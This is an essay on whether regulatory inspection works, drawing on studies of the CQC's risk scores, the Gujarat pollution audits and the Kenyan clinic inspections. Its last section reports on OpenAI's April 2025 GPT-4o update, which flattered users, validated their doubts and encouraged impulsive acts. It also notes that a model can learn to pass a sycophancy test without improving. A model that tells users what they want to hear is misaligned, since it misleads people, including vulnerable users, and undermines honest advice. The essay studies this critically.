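The CQC called the score Intelligent Monitoring and built it from about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff and patient surveys, and whistleblower reports (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016, *Intelligent Monitoring?*). For most indicators, analysts measured how far an NHS trust was from the average trust, after moving the most extreme values closer to the rest so that they did not distort the comparison. For others, they compared the trust with a fixed target. A trust got no points for an indicator that showed no evidence of risk, one for "risk" and two for "elevated risk". Its score was its total points as a percentage of the maximum possible.

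Suppose all 150 indicators apply to a trust, so the maximum is 300 points. If six indicators show risk, at one point each, and three show elevated risk, at two points each, the trust gets 12 points and its score is 4%. The CQC sorted trusts into six bands and put those scoring 7% or more in the riskiest band.

Every indicator had the same weight. Beaussier and colleagues point out that the share of staff vaccinated against flu counted as much as the number of "never events", serious mistakes such as operating on the wrong part of the body. The CQC's previous system had weighted its roughly 1,400 indicators, but it was so complicated that inspectors took little notice of it. Both systems also compared trusts mostly with each other, so a trust where patients waited far too long would look normal if patients waited as long everywhere else.

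### Risk-based checks and random checks

There was some reason to expect a risk score to work. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bardsley and colleagues as an early sign of success for the first such system. The Healthcare Commission used that system to check trusts' declarations about themselves. Inspectors visited some trusts because of their risk scores and others at random, and 13 of the 17 trusts they found had claimed too much for 2006–07 came from the high-risk group. If the two groups were equal in size, about 30% of the high-risk trusts had claimed too much, compared with about 10% of the randomly chosen ones.

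So the data did help inspectors find false declarations. The random visits also gave the Commission a rough idea of how many it was missing. If 10% of the unvisited trusts had also made false declarations, that would be roughly 30 trusts. Four cases are too few for a firm estimate, but without the random visits the Commission could not have estimated the number at all.

Finding a false declaration is easier than finding a dangerous hospital, though. The Healthcare Commission's analysts correctly selected Stafford for inspection in 2007, but its inspectors then passed the trust on every standard they checked.

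### Whether the scores predicted inspection results

Griffiths and colleagues studied 103 inspections of 90 hospital trusts, the results of which the CQC published between October 2013 and September 2015. They compared each trust's last score before inspection with the rating inspectors then gave it ("outstanding", "good", "requires improvement" or "inadequate").

| Risk bands before inspection | Inspections | Result afterwards | Number | Share |
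|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three riskier bands | 50 | "Requires improvement" or "inadequate" | 39 | 78% |
| Three safer bands | 53 | "Requires improvement" or "inadequate" | 43 | 81% |
| Riskiest band only | 27 | "Inadequate" | 6 | 22% |
| All other bands | 76 | "Inadequate" | 7 | 9% |

Inspectors gave a poor rating to 78% of trusts in the riskier bands and 81% of those in the safer bands, so there is no sign that the score worked. Griffiths and colleagues emphasise that the bands were wrong in 54 of the 103 cases, but that is a slightly less fair measure than comparing the percentages. Inspectors rated 82 trusts poorly and the riskier bands held only 50, so even a perfect ranking would have been wrong in 32 cases.

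The score did somewhat better at finding the very worst trusts. The riskiest band of 27 trusts contained six of the 13 that inspectors rated "inadequate", whereas a random choice of 27 would have contained three or four. But chance could easily explain the difference, especially as the authors tried several ways of dividing the bands and this was the most favourable. Inspecting only the riskiest band would also have missed the other seven inadequate trusts.

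The CQC may have brought forward or delayed some inspections because of information that was not in the score. That could have made the score look better or worse than it was.

In *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the CQC had useful indicators but combined them badly. They let a statistical model choose the weights for 57 indicators across 120 trusts, fitted it to the half that the CQC inspected first, and used it to predict the ratings of the other half. The model matched every rating in the first half, but only 24% in the second, one percentage point better than chance.

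A model with 57 adjustable weights, fitted to only about 60 trusts, can match almost any set of ratings, including the parts due to luck. It would then predict badly even if a few indicators were informative, so the 24% is not proof that the indicators were worthless. Allen and colleagues also tried machine learning and found no useful model. The CQC had the same small number of trusts, so it could hardly have found the right weights either.

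### Why rare failures are hard to find in the data

A score that adds up many indicators can hide serious harm. Suppose a trust's only warnings are "elevated risk" for deaths and for whistleblower reports. Those two together should cause alarm, but they give the trust only four points out of 300, a score of 1.3%, which is in the safest band.

Most of the data also described whole trusts. If a maternity unit treats 5% of a trust's patients and gets twice the usual rate of complaints, the trust's overall rate rises by only 5%, too little to notice. Allen and colleagues recommend collecting separate figures for each unit, which would help, but chance affects the figures more when units are small. Suppose a unit of average quality averages two deaths a year. In any one year, it has about a one in seven chance of four or more. In a country with 120 such units, about 17 would have at least double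 the expected deaths by chance alone, and a dangerous unit would be hard to pick out among them.

Serious failures also differ from each other. Stafford was short of nurses, while at Morecambe Bay midwives and doctors barely cooperated. An indicator that would have revealed the problem at one might have looked normal at the other, and there are too few such cases to train a model to recognise what they have in common.

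A narrower signal can work better, as the alerts about death rates did at Stafford, but only if somebody follows it up. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* examined the CQC's records of 204 such alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC asked the trust to investigate 79% of the alerts about a new problem, but only 44% of those that followed another alert at the same trust for the same condition within the past year. The CQC may have had good reasons for this, such as an investigation already under way, but for most alerts the researchers found no record of why it had decided as it did.

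### Expert teams and how far they agree

The old inspection teams had two to five members and stayed for two or three days. The new ones were much larger and included doctors, nurses, NHS managers and "experts by experience", who had used health services or helped others use them. Small groups each took one service, such as maternity or emergency care. They judged whether it was safe, effective, caring, responsive to patients' needs and well led, and met twice a day to compare notes. The CQC usually announced the main visit 16 to 20 weeks ahead, which gave hospitals time to prepare. Inspectors could also return unannounced.

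*How do CQC hospital inspections measure up?* (Addicott and Walshe, 2014) found that hospital staff generally thought the new inspections more credible and less likely to miss anything serious. Staff and inspectors both said that the reports mostly described problems the hospital already knew about, and some wondered what such an expensive exercise was for. But an inspection can be very valuable even if it only tells outsiders what insiders already know. At Stafford and Morecambe Bay, people inside the hospital had known about the worst problems for years, while nobody outside had. A more serious weakness was that hospitals, and the bodies meant to hold them to account, were often unsure who had to do what after a report came out.

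A hospital's rating should not depend on who inspects it. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* by sending ten short passages from old inspection reports to people who had just taken part in inspections. The 286 who completed the task rated each passage and decided which of the five questions it was about. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. They then simulated groups of five inspectors deciding by majority vote.

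Inspectors' agreement on ratings was about 0.79 for individuals and 0.85 for groups of five. This is good agreement, though one passage split the inspectors almost evenly between "good" and "requires improvement". They agreed much less about which question a passage belonged to, with 0.34 for individuals and 0.55 for groups. This makes the separate grades for each question less meaningful, because one team might count a missing interpreter against a ward's safety and another against its responsiveness.

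Interviews revealed deeper disagreements. A member of one team asked how a department could be "good" after three never events in six months. A colleague replied that the department's measures to prevent another were the best they had ever seen. Both points are reasonable, but a one-word rating cannot convey both.

The experiment tested how inspectors interpret evidence, not how well they collect it. The two inspectors who judged Stafford's cleanliness from documents might have agreed perfectly, but that would not show that the documents were adequate evidence.

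### Whether hospitals became safer

*The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) examined pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position, and falls that injured patients. Both depend heavily on nursing. The study followed 150 trusts from April 2012 to June 2016. In the year when the CQC was changing its methods, it inspected 66 of these trusts the new way, 46 the old way, and 38 not at all.

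Both kinds of harm were already becoming less common in all three groups. At trusts that had the new inspections, pressure ulcers fell by about 4.8 per 10,000 patients each month before inspection and by about 1.2 afterwards. Improvement also slowed at uninspected trusts, from 7.7 to 2.4, so inspection is a less likely cause of the slowdown than something that affected all three groups, such as the easiest improvements having already been made. Neither the old inspections nor the new ones had a clear benefit.

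The evidence is limited because staff counted the falls and ulcers themselves, on one day a month, and the CQC had not chosen at random which trusts got the new inspections. The study would also have missed improvements in surgery or maternity care. Another analysis of the same two harms, *Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspections reduce adverse events on acute hospitals*, reports a benefit at poorly performing trusts. It singled out 47 trusts that had not been improving before their inspection. A run of bad months is often partly bad luck, so some of these trusts would probably have improved anyway.

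### The Dash review

In 2021 the CQC adopted a strategy that relied even more on data. It planned to update its judgments as new information arrived and to send inspectors where the data suggested problems. It also replaced its computer systems, moved its specialist inspectors into mixed local teams, and introduced a single framework for assessing everything from care homes to hospitals. One of its senior executives later said it was "bonkers" to do all this at once.

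The government asked Penelope Dash, a doctor, to review the results. The pandemic had interrupted routine inspections in 2020, and they had not recovered. Dash (2024), in *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*, drew on figures in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024):

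| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year, all services | 15,757 (2019) | 6,734 (2023) |
| Average age of an overall rating | 2 years (2020) | 3 years 11 months (2024) |
| Average wait for re-inspection after "inadequate" | 87 days (2015) | 136 days (2024) |
| Average wait for re-inspection after "requires improvement" | 142 days (2015) | 360 days (2024) |

General hospitals rated "inadequate" waited longer than most, 264 days on average. The oldest current rating of an NHS hospital dated from June 2014. Even a recent date could be misleading, because the CQC sometimes combined new findings with old ones. Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester had an overall rating from 2023, but three of the five grades used to produce it dated from 2019.

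Inspectors also had to work outside their own fields, so someone who normally inspected care homes might have to help inspect a mental health service. The interim report had found that some inspectors had never been inside a hospital, according to National Health Executive's *Future of the Care Quality Commission determined*. In the first eight months of the new framework, no assessment of a hospital or specialist service considered whether staff were caring, although neglect on the wards had made Stafford notorious.

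The CQC expects hospital managers to listen to their staff, but it apparently did not listen when many of its own staff warned that the changes would go wrong. One of them told Dash that "leaders went ahead anyway".

Dash nonetheless calls the idea of continuous, data-led assessment sensible, as long as the data are good and somebody reviews them promptly. The studies of Intelligent Monitoring give reason to doubt this. A regulator can reasonably use data to decide which hospitals to visit first, but it needs strong evidence before using data to decide which to skip, and the CQC lacked that evidence. Griffiths and colleagues had suggested visiting every trust in turn, or choosing some at random, even if that meant longer gaps between visits.

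### Reform, and maternity care in Leeds

Sir Mike Richards reached the same conclusions in a second review, the Care Quality Commission's *Review of CQC's single assessment framework and its implementation* (2024). The CQC accepted the main recommendations of both reviews. It promised in *CQC responds to reviews by Dr Penny Dash* (2024) to organise itself around expertise again, with at least three chief inspectors, for hospitals, primary care and social care. The government chose Sir Julian Hartley as the CQC's new chief executive, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Final report into Care Quality Commission identifies significant internal failings*.

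Hartley had run Leeds Teaching Hospitals, whose two maternity units the CQC rated "good". In January 2025 BBC News reported that the deaths of at least 56 babies and two mothers there over five years might have been preventable. That June, after new inspections, the CQC downgraded both units to "inadequate". In October the government ordered an inquiry into the trust's maternity care, and Hartley resigned from the CQC within days.

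Care in Leeds may have been better when the CQC first rated it "good", so the rating may have been right at the time. But parents who looked it up in 2024 could not have known that it was no longer accurate.

Maternity ratings may be weak evidence even when they are new. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* cites earlier research that found no association between the CQC's ratings of maternity services and measures of their performance, before or after inspection. Dash credits the CQC with exposing poor maternity care at Morecambe Bay, which is hard to reconcile with Kirkup's account that the CQC registered the trust without conditions while the problems continued.

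### The case for ratings

In a CQC survey that Dash quotes, 76% of respondents had looked at the inspection report and rating when choosing a care home, and one in ten had changed their choice after checking. Families choosing a care home have few other independent sources of information, and the home is often small enough for one grade to describe it. Local authorities also use ratings to decide which homes to pay, and banks use them to decide which homes to lend to.

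Ratings are less useful to hospital patients, since an ambulance crew or a family doctor often decides where they go. But published ratings can put pressure on managers. Addicott and Walshe found that some hospital staff used inspections to draw attention to problems their leaders had neglected. Without ratings, such staff would lose a source of support, and the public would have to rely on what hospitals chose to reveal.

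These are good arguments for rating individual services and showing clearly when inspectors last visited, but not for leaving a rating in place for ten years. Ratings could instead expire after a fixed period, with "good" changing to "not recently inspected". One advantage is that this would embarrass the CQC whenever it fell behind on inspections.

### Regulation that supports learning

Better inspections may not be enough if hospitals treat them as a test to pass. In *Reimagining healthcare regulation to enable improvement, learning, and safety* (*BMJ*, March 2026), Kok, Clark and colleagues argue that regulators should put more effort into helping hospitals learn. They would keep enforcement for serious failings, but they want regulators to study the effects of their own rules, train inspectors in how safety improves, and meet regularly with doctors and patients to discuss what is going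 wrong.

In one of their examples, the Dutch health inspectorate published how often each hospital's bowel operations led to leaks at the join. Surgeons can avoid a leak by giving the patient a stoma, an opening in the abdomen, instead of rejoining the bowel. One hospital reduced its leaks partly by creating more stomas. The inspectorate learned of this at one of its twice-yearly meetings with the surgeons' professional society and revised the measure. In the United States, by contrast, the Joint Commission's standards on treating pain contributed to doctors overprescribing drugs, and the harm went unnoticed for longer because few people reported back on how the standards worked in practice.

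The Dutch example is persuasive, because no inspector reading the leak figures would have discovered the problem. But the authors chose their examples to illustrate an argument, and they do not compare hospitals under the two approaches. In another example, dental care improved in English care homes after a series of CQC inspections and a national report, but it also improved in homes that inspectors had not visited, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Some of the authors work for the CQC or the Dutch inspectorate, so they know the work well but have an interest in how people judge it.

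Learning together also requires hospitals to be honest about their failures. Most doctors and managers probably would be if they did not expect punishment. But managers at Stafford answered questions about death rates with reassurances, and managers at Morecambe Bay were slow to hand over a critical report. A regulator that treated these trusts as partners in learning would have been easier to mislead. So such a regulator would still need some inspectors who arrive unannounced and check what they are told.

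## Field experiments on inspection in India and Kenya

Few of the studies described so far could isolate the effect of inspection. Three field experiments could, because researchers randomly chose which sites got a different kind of inspection. Two were on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, and the third was on clinics and hospitals in Kenya. They are the best evidence that inspection can work, and give some idea of when it doesn't.

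### Auditors chosen by the factory

Gujarat's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 factories. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought government inspections were failing, required many of the more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as American hospitals choose and pay their accreditors. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent their report to the factory and the regulator.

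The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013), although the system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator did nothing with them.

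### The new rules

The researchers and the regulator tested new rules with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 by lottery to follow the new rules in 2009 and 2010 and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. A second team, from engineering colleges that never audited these factories, visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not where the next one would be.

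In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Late in the experiment, the second team also took measurements at some factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

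### More honest reports, and less pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke. The second team found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, much as ambulance response times in England did just below eight minutes.

| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
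|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, all pollutants, old rules | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| Over the limit, all pollutants, new rules | 33.1% | 38.5% |
| Just under the limit, particulates only, old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Just under the limit, particulates only, new rules | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The gap between reported and actual violations shrank by roughly 80%, from about 29 percentage points to about five. But auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, as the last row shows.

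Factories knew the date of an audit and could run their filters that day, whereas the second team arrived without notice, so some of the gap under the old rules may not have been due to lying. But advance notice would not explain why so many readings fell in one narrow band, or why the gap nearly closed under the new rules, when factories still knew the dates. The second team also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor could save money by writing down a number that just passed instead of taking a measurement, even at a factory where an honest measurement would have looked better.

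Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories that had not chosen them than at factories that had. The improvement was therefore not due to better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at factories from both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a drop that EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, puts at 28%. Most of the drop was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits, though they describe these figures as far from definitive.

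However, the number of factories that met the legal limits barely rose. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most, but they had been so far over the limits that they could make large cuts and still break the law. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but factories whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere averaged 191.

The dirtiest factories probably responded most because an honest audit was much more likely to bring them serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

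### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test the parts separately. Some parts would probably fail on their own. If auditors got a higher fee but nobody repeated their measurements, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient, which would weaken the effect of the repeat measurements. Randomly assigned auditors would still have a reason to skip measurements if the fee did not cover the cost of taking them.

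The evidence is weaker for two parts of the new rules, pay for accuracy and visits by a second team. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at the factories under the new rules but not at the others. The timing suggests that the change in pay caused the jump, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately after the second team had visited one of their factories. Those visits did not affect their pay, so they had presumably realised that they might be caught.

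Gujarat adopted a version of the reform in January 2015. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the new guidelines assign auditors at random, stop factories from negotiating the audit fee, and provide for random checks by independent technical staff. That list does not include pay for accuracy, despite the evidence for it. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

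### Why extra inspections achieved little

The same researchers ran a second experiment at the same time, on the regulator's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at 480 factories chosen at random from a group of 960, some of which were also in the audit experiment. Pollution fell only slightly. Some factories that would have been just over the limit came in just under it, but pollution from the heavy polluters did not fall much.

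The regulator could force a factory to change. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) describes one factory that inspectors visited in September 2008 and the regulator ordered to close the following January. The owner installed new equipment within weeks. Inspectors returned twice, and in May the regulator ordered the factory to close again. It lifted the order in June, after the owner had changed the production process. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections the experiment had added, so they did not ignore those inspections for being part of an experiment.

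The extra visits achieved little because the regulator already knew where many of the worst polluters were. When it chose which factories to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, but it might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits uncovered more factories moderately over the limit, but no more polluting at five or ten times the limit. The regulator rarely punished moderate violations severely, so most of what the extra visits found had few consequences. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* compares this to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. An average factory could have been inspected every day without being penalised.

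Random visits add little in this situation. Suppose five of 100 factories pollute badly enough for the regulator to close them, and the regulator already inspects four of those five regularly. A random extra visit then has a one in 100 chance of reaching the fifth. The other 99 in 100 visits would go to factories the regulator already knows about or would not close.

The researchers also modeled how factories respond to the threat of penalties. In the model's simulations, inspections of factories the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the experiment's results. Discretion therefore seems to have been valuable in Gujarat, whereas the CQC's risk scores in England barely helped it find poor hospitals. One likely reason is that heavy pollution tends to persist and inspectors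 can measure it, so past visits help the regulator choose which factories to inspect next.

But the regulator's information was still poor. It judged a factory's pollution for a whole year from a couple of checks of about half an hour each. A few random visits are still worth making, as the Healthcare Commission's were, but finding more violations would not have been enough in Gujarat. Microeconomic Insights recommends milder but more certain penalties and better information, for example from sensors that send continuous readings directly to the regulator.

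### Inspecting every clinic in Kenya

Frequent inspection had a much larger effect in Kenya. Inspectors had been visiting only about 4% of health facilities a year, and 53% of private facilities in the counties studied had no valid licence. *Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) describes a new system that the government developed with a World Bank team and tested in three counties for 13 months from November 2016.

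Inspectors used a checklist of 471 items, which every facility received in advance. Unlicensed facilities and those scoring less than 10% faced immediate closure. Facilities scoring 11% to 40% had three months to improve before the next inspection, and those scoring 41% to 60% had six. Officials were supposed to close any facility in these two groups that had not reached a higher category by the third inspection. Only facilities scoring above 60% faced no threat of closure, and about 97% had scored below that level before the experiment.

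When officials close a bad clinic, its patients go elsewhere, so comparing individual clinics could have misled the researchers. They therefore grouped the 1,348 facilities into 273 local markets. A lottery assigned 186 markets to the new inspections and left 87 as they were. In 96 of the 186, inspectors also posted a letter grade in each facility, and staff gave out flyers explaining the results.

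The researchers' own teams scored the facilities three to eight months after the inspections ended. The average facility in an inspected market scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than one in an uninspected market. The gain was 0.33 for the average patient, because private facilities, which improved most, treated fewer people. Public facilities improved by 0.31 without extra money.

The inspections did not reduce people's use of health care, even among the poor, and the average patient did not pay more. Private facilities that had been unlicensed were 8.9 percentage points more likely to close in inspected markets, and visits to public facilities rose by 19%. Public facilities charged far less, so the move towards them would have held down the average price even if some private clinics had raised their fees. Nearly all patients lived in markets with a public facility, and closing private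 clinics in places without one could leave people with nowhere to get care.

Inspectors never fully controlled the unlicensed clinics. When one closed, another often opened, or the same one reopened without a licence. About 87% of the improvement came from facilities getting better, and only about 5% from bad ones closing.

The inspections were also cheap. A mentoring scheme for private clinics in Tanzania cost more than $8,000 per clinic, at least 26 times as much as the Kenyan inspections. It raised safety scores by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for similar facilities in Kenya.

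Posting the grades made no detectable difference. This is surprising because hospitals in the Wisconsin experiment tried harder to improve when their results were published. Perhaps Kenyan managers who already feared closure did not need the threat of embarrassment to make them improve. Bedoya and colleagues suggest another explanation, that patients can see for themselves many of the things on the checklist, such as whether a nurse uses a new needle.

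The contrast with Gujarat's extra inspections is probably due more to the starting point and the penalties than to the number of visits. Kenya went from almost no inspection to regular inspection, and nearly every facility could face closure if it did not improve. Gujarat added visits to an existing system that punished only extreme offenders. Kenya also selected only the best 12 candidates from a training course as inspectors, and a national scheme might not find enough people of that standard.

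### What the safety score leaves out

The Kenyan checklist mostly covered what a facility had, such as equipment, supplies and written procedures. Posting a printed procedure could earn as much credit as installing an expensive waste system. The largest gains were in infrastructure, equipment and supplies, so facilities did not simply pick the cheapest items. But the researchers had no data on deaths or infections.

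Before the reform, staff followed safe practice 87% of the time for injections and blood samples but only 2% of the time for hand hygiene. A clinic can raise its score by installing a basin, but patients are safer only if staff use it. In the South African accreditation trial, scores rose with little sign that care improved. Kenyan patients probably did benefit, since many clinics had lacked basic equipment, but the Kenyan trial cannot show by how much. A hospital that already has the equipment would have less to gain from this kind of inspection.

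### Failures that are rare or hidden

The Gujarat auditors' reports were easy to check because a factory that was polluting when they visited was usually still polluting ten days later, and a second team could measure the pollution. If a support worker hits a patient, there may be nothing left to measure, and a second team would depend on the same staff and notes as the first.

Rare failures also make it hard to reward accuracy. Suppose a team audits 15 hospitals a year, 5% of hospitals are seriously failing, and a second team rechecks three of the 15. The chance that any of those three is failing is only about 14%, so the first team could pass every hospital without looking and still appear perfectly accurate and collect the bonus in roughly six years out of seven. In Gujarat, by contrast, 44% of readings under the old rules were over the limit, so rechecking three at random would have had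 a more than 80% chance of exposing an auditor who passed everything.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an overseer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the auditor reports it. Overseers of hospital inspectors could, for example, slip a few altered patient records into the files and count how many the inspectors notice. This would test auditors on failures that are otherwise too rare to use as a test, but only on the kinds the overseer thought to plant.

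Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally also removes only the reasons they may have to hide what they find. The inspectors who passed Stafford in 2007 had no such reason, because the hospital neither chose nor paid them.

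## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively. When someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. The update had passed the company's own checks and trial users had liked it, but OpenAI started withdrawing it four days after the release began.

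AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or justified. Flattery is its mildest form. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems. The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

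### A training signal from the thumbs-up button

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, then on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", which stand for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

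The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff mainly blamed the weight given to conversations that users had liked.

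Sycophancy has sources other than user approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Even models that had learned only from text tended to defer to a claim in the user's question. They rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every model with later training did so. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that social forms of sycophancy, such as unearned validation, usually rose most when models learned from example answers, before any training on people's preferences. Removing the thumbs-up data would therefore not have made ChatGPT frank. Adding that data is still a likely cause of the sudden change in April, because it was one of the few things OpenAI had altered.

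### What the checks found

OpenAI tested the update in four ways. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on safety tests. Staff also chatted with it at length, which they called a "vibe check". In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's.

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidance for its models discouraged it and the company had researchers working on related problems. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

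Engineers had made many candidate versions and put the best few through A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers who chatted with HH felt its behaviour was slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal review, in which case the company had a more precise warning than its decision-makers considered.

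OpenAI launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, because experienced testers can find something to dislike in almost any change of tone, and a company that gave in to every such complaint would release very little. But even weak evidence was a good enough reason to wait, because a delay would have done little harm if the testers were wrong. ChatGPT's users would have kept the old version for a few more weeks while OpenAI looked into the complaint, whereas closing Stafford's emergency department would have left local people without one.

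### How approval can rise while the product gets worse

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer just after reading it. A man who shows ChatGPT a bad business plan may give its praise a thumbs-up, and that rating stays in the data even if the plan loses him his savings a year later. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

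The A/B test of HH could not correct this error because it also measured approval. Training pushed the model towards answers that users liked, engineers then picked the candidate that users liked best, and managers used its popularity to justify launching it. The test was therefore much like a second hospital inspection that relies on the same records as the first.

Averages also hide harm to small groups. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, about 70 users in a hypothetical trial of 100,000 would show such signs. Suppose each user rates one answer, and half of the ratings are positive under the old model. If the new model is so bad for those 70 users that they all give it a thumbs-down, but everyone else's approval rises by two percentage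 points, overall approval would still rise by 1.96 points.

Even that example is optimistic, because it assumes that people who are harmed will complain. Someone who believes his family is spying on him may be grateful to a chatbot that agrees. Harold Shipman's patients were satisfied with their doctor, and a survey of vulnerable users alone might likewise have found them happy with HH.

Counting how often people return can be even more misleading. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that treats daily use as success will count some of its worst-off users as successes.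 OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people come back to a product because it is useful, which is surely true of most of them.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the update was a failure. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring a version from late March, which took about 24 hours. The March version was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

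OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It also promised to try some updates on volunteers first, give users more control over ChatGPT's personality, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI kept the promise about testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August with the model that replaced GPT-4o, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the new default model, where lower is better. In early trials on real conversations, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the test results harder to interpret. Issues in Science and Technology's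 *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* warns that when a test feeds directly into training, a model can learn to do well on the test without becoming safer in use. The fall in real conversations is more reassuring, although OpenAI measured that too.

OpenAI then repeated part of the original mistake by launching GPT-5 without tests for emotional dependence or for conversations with people showing signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of such tests, which the company later ran on the August version and on an updated version from October.

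| Share of difficult test conversations handled acceptably | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
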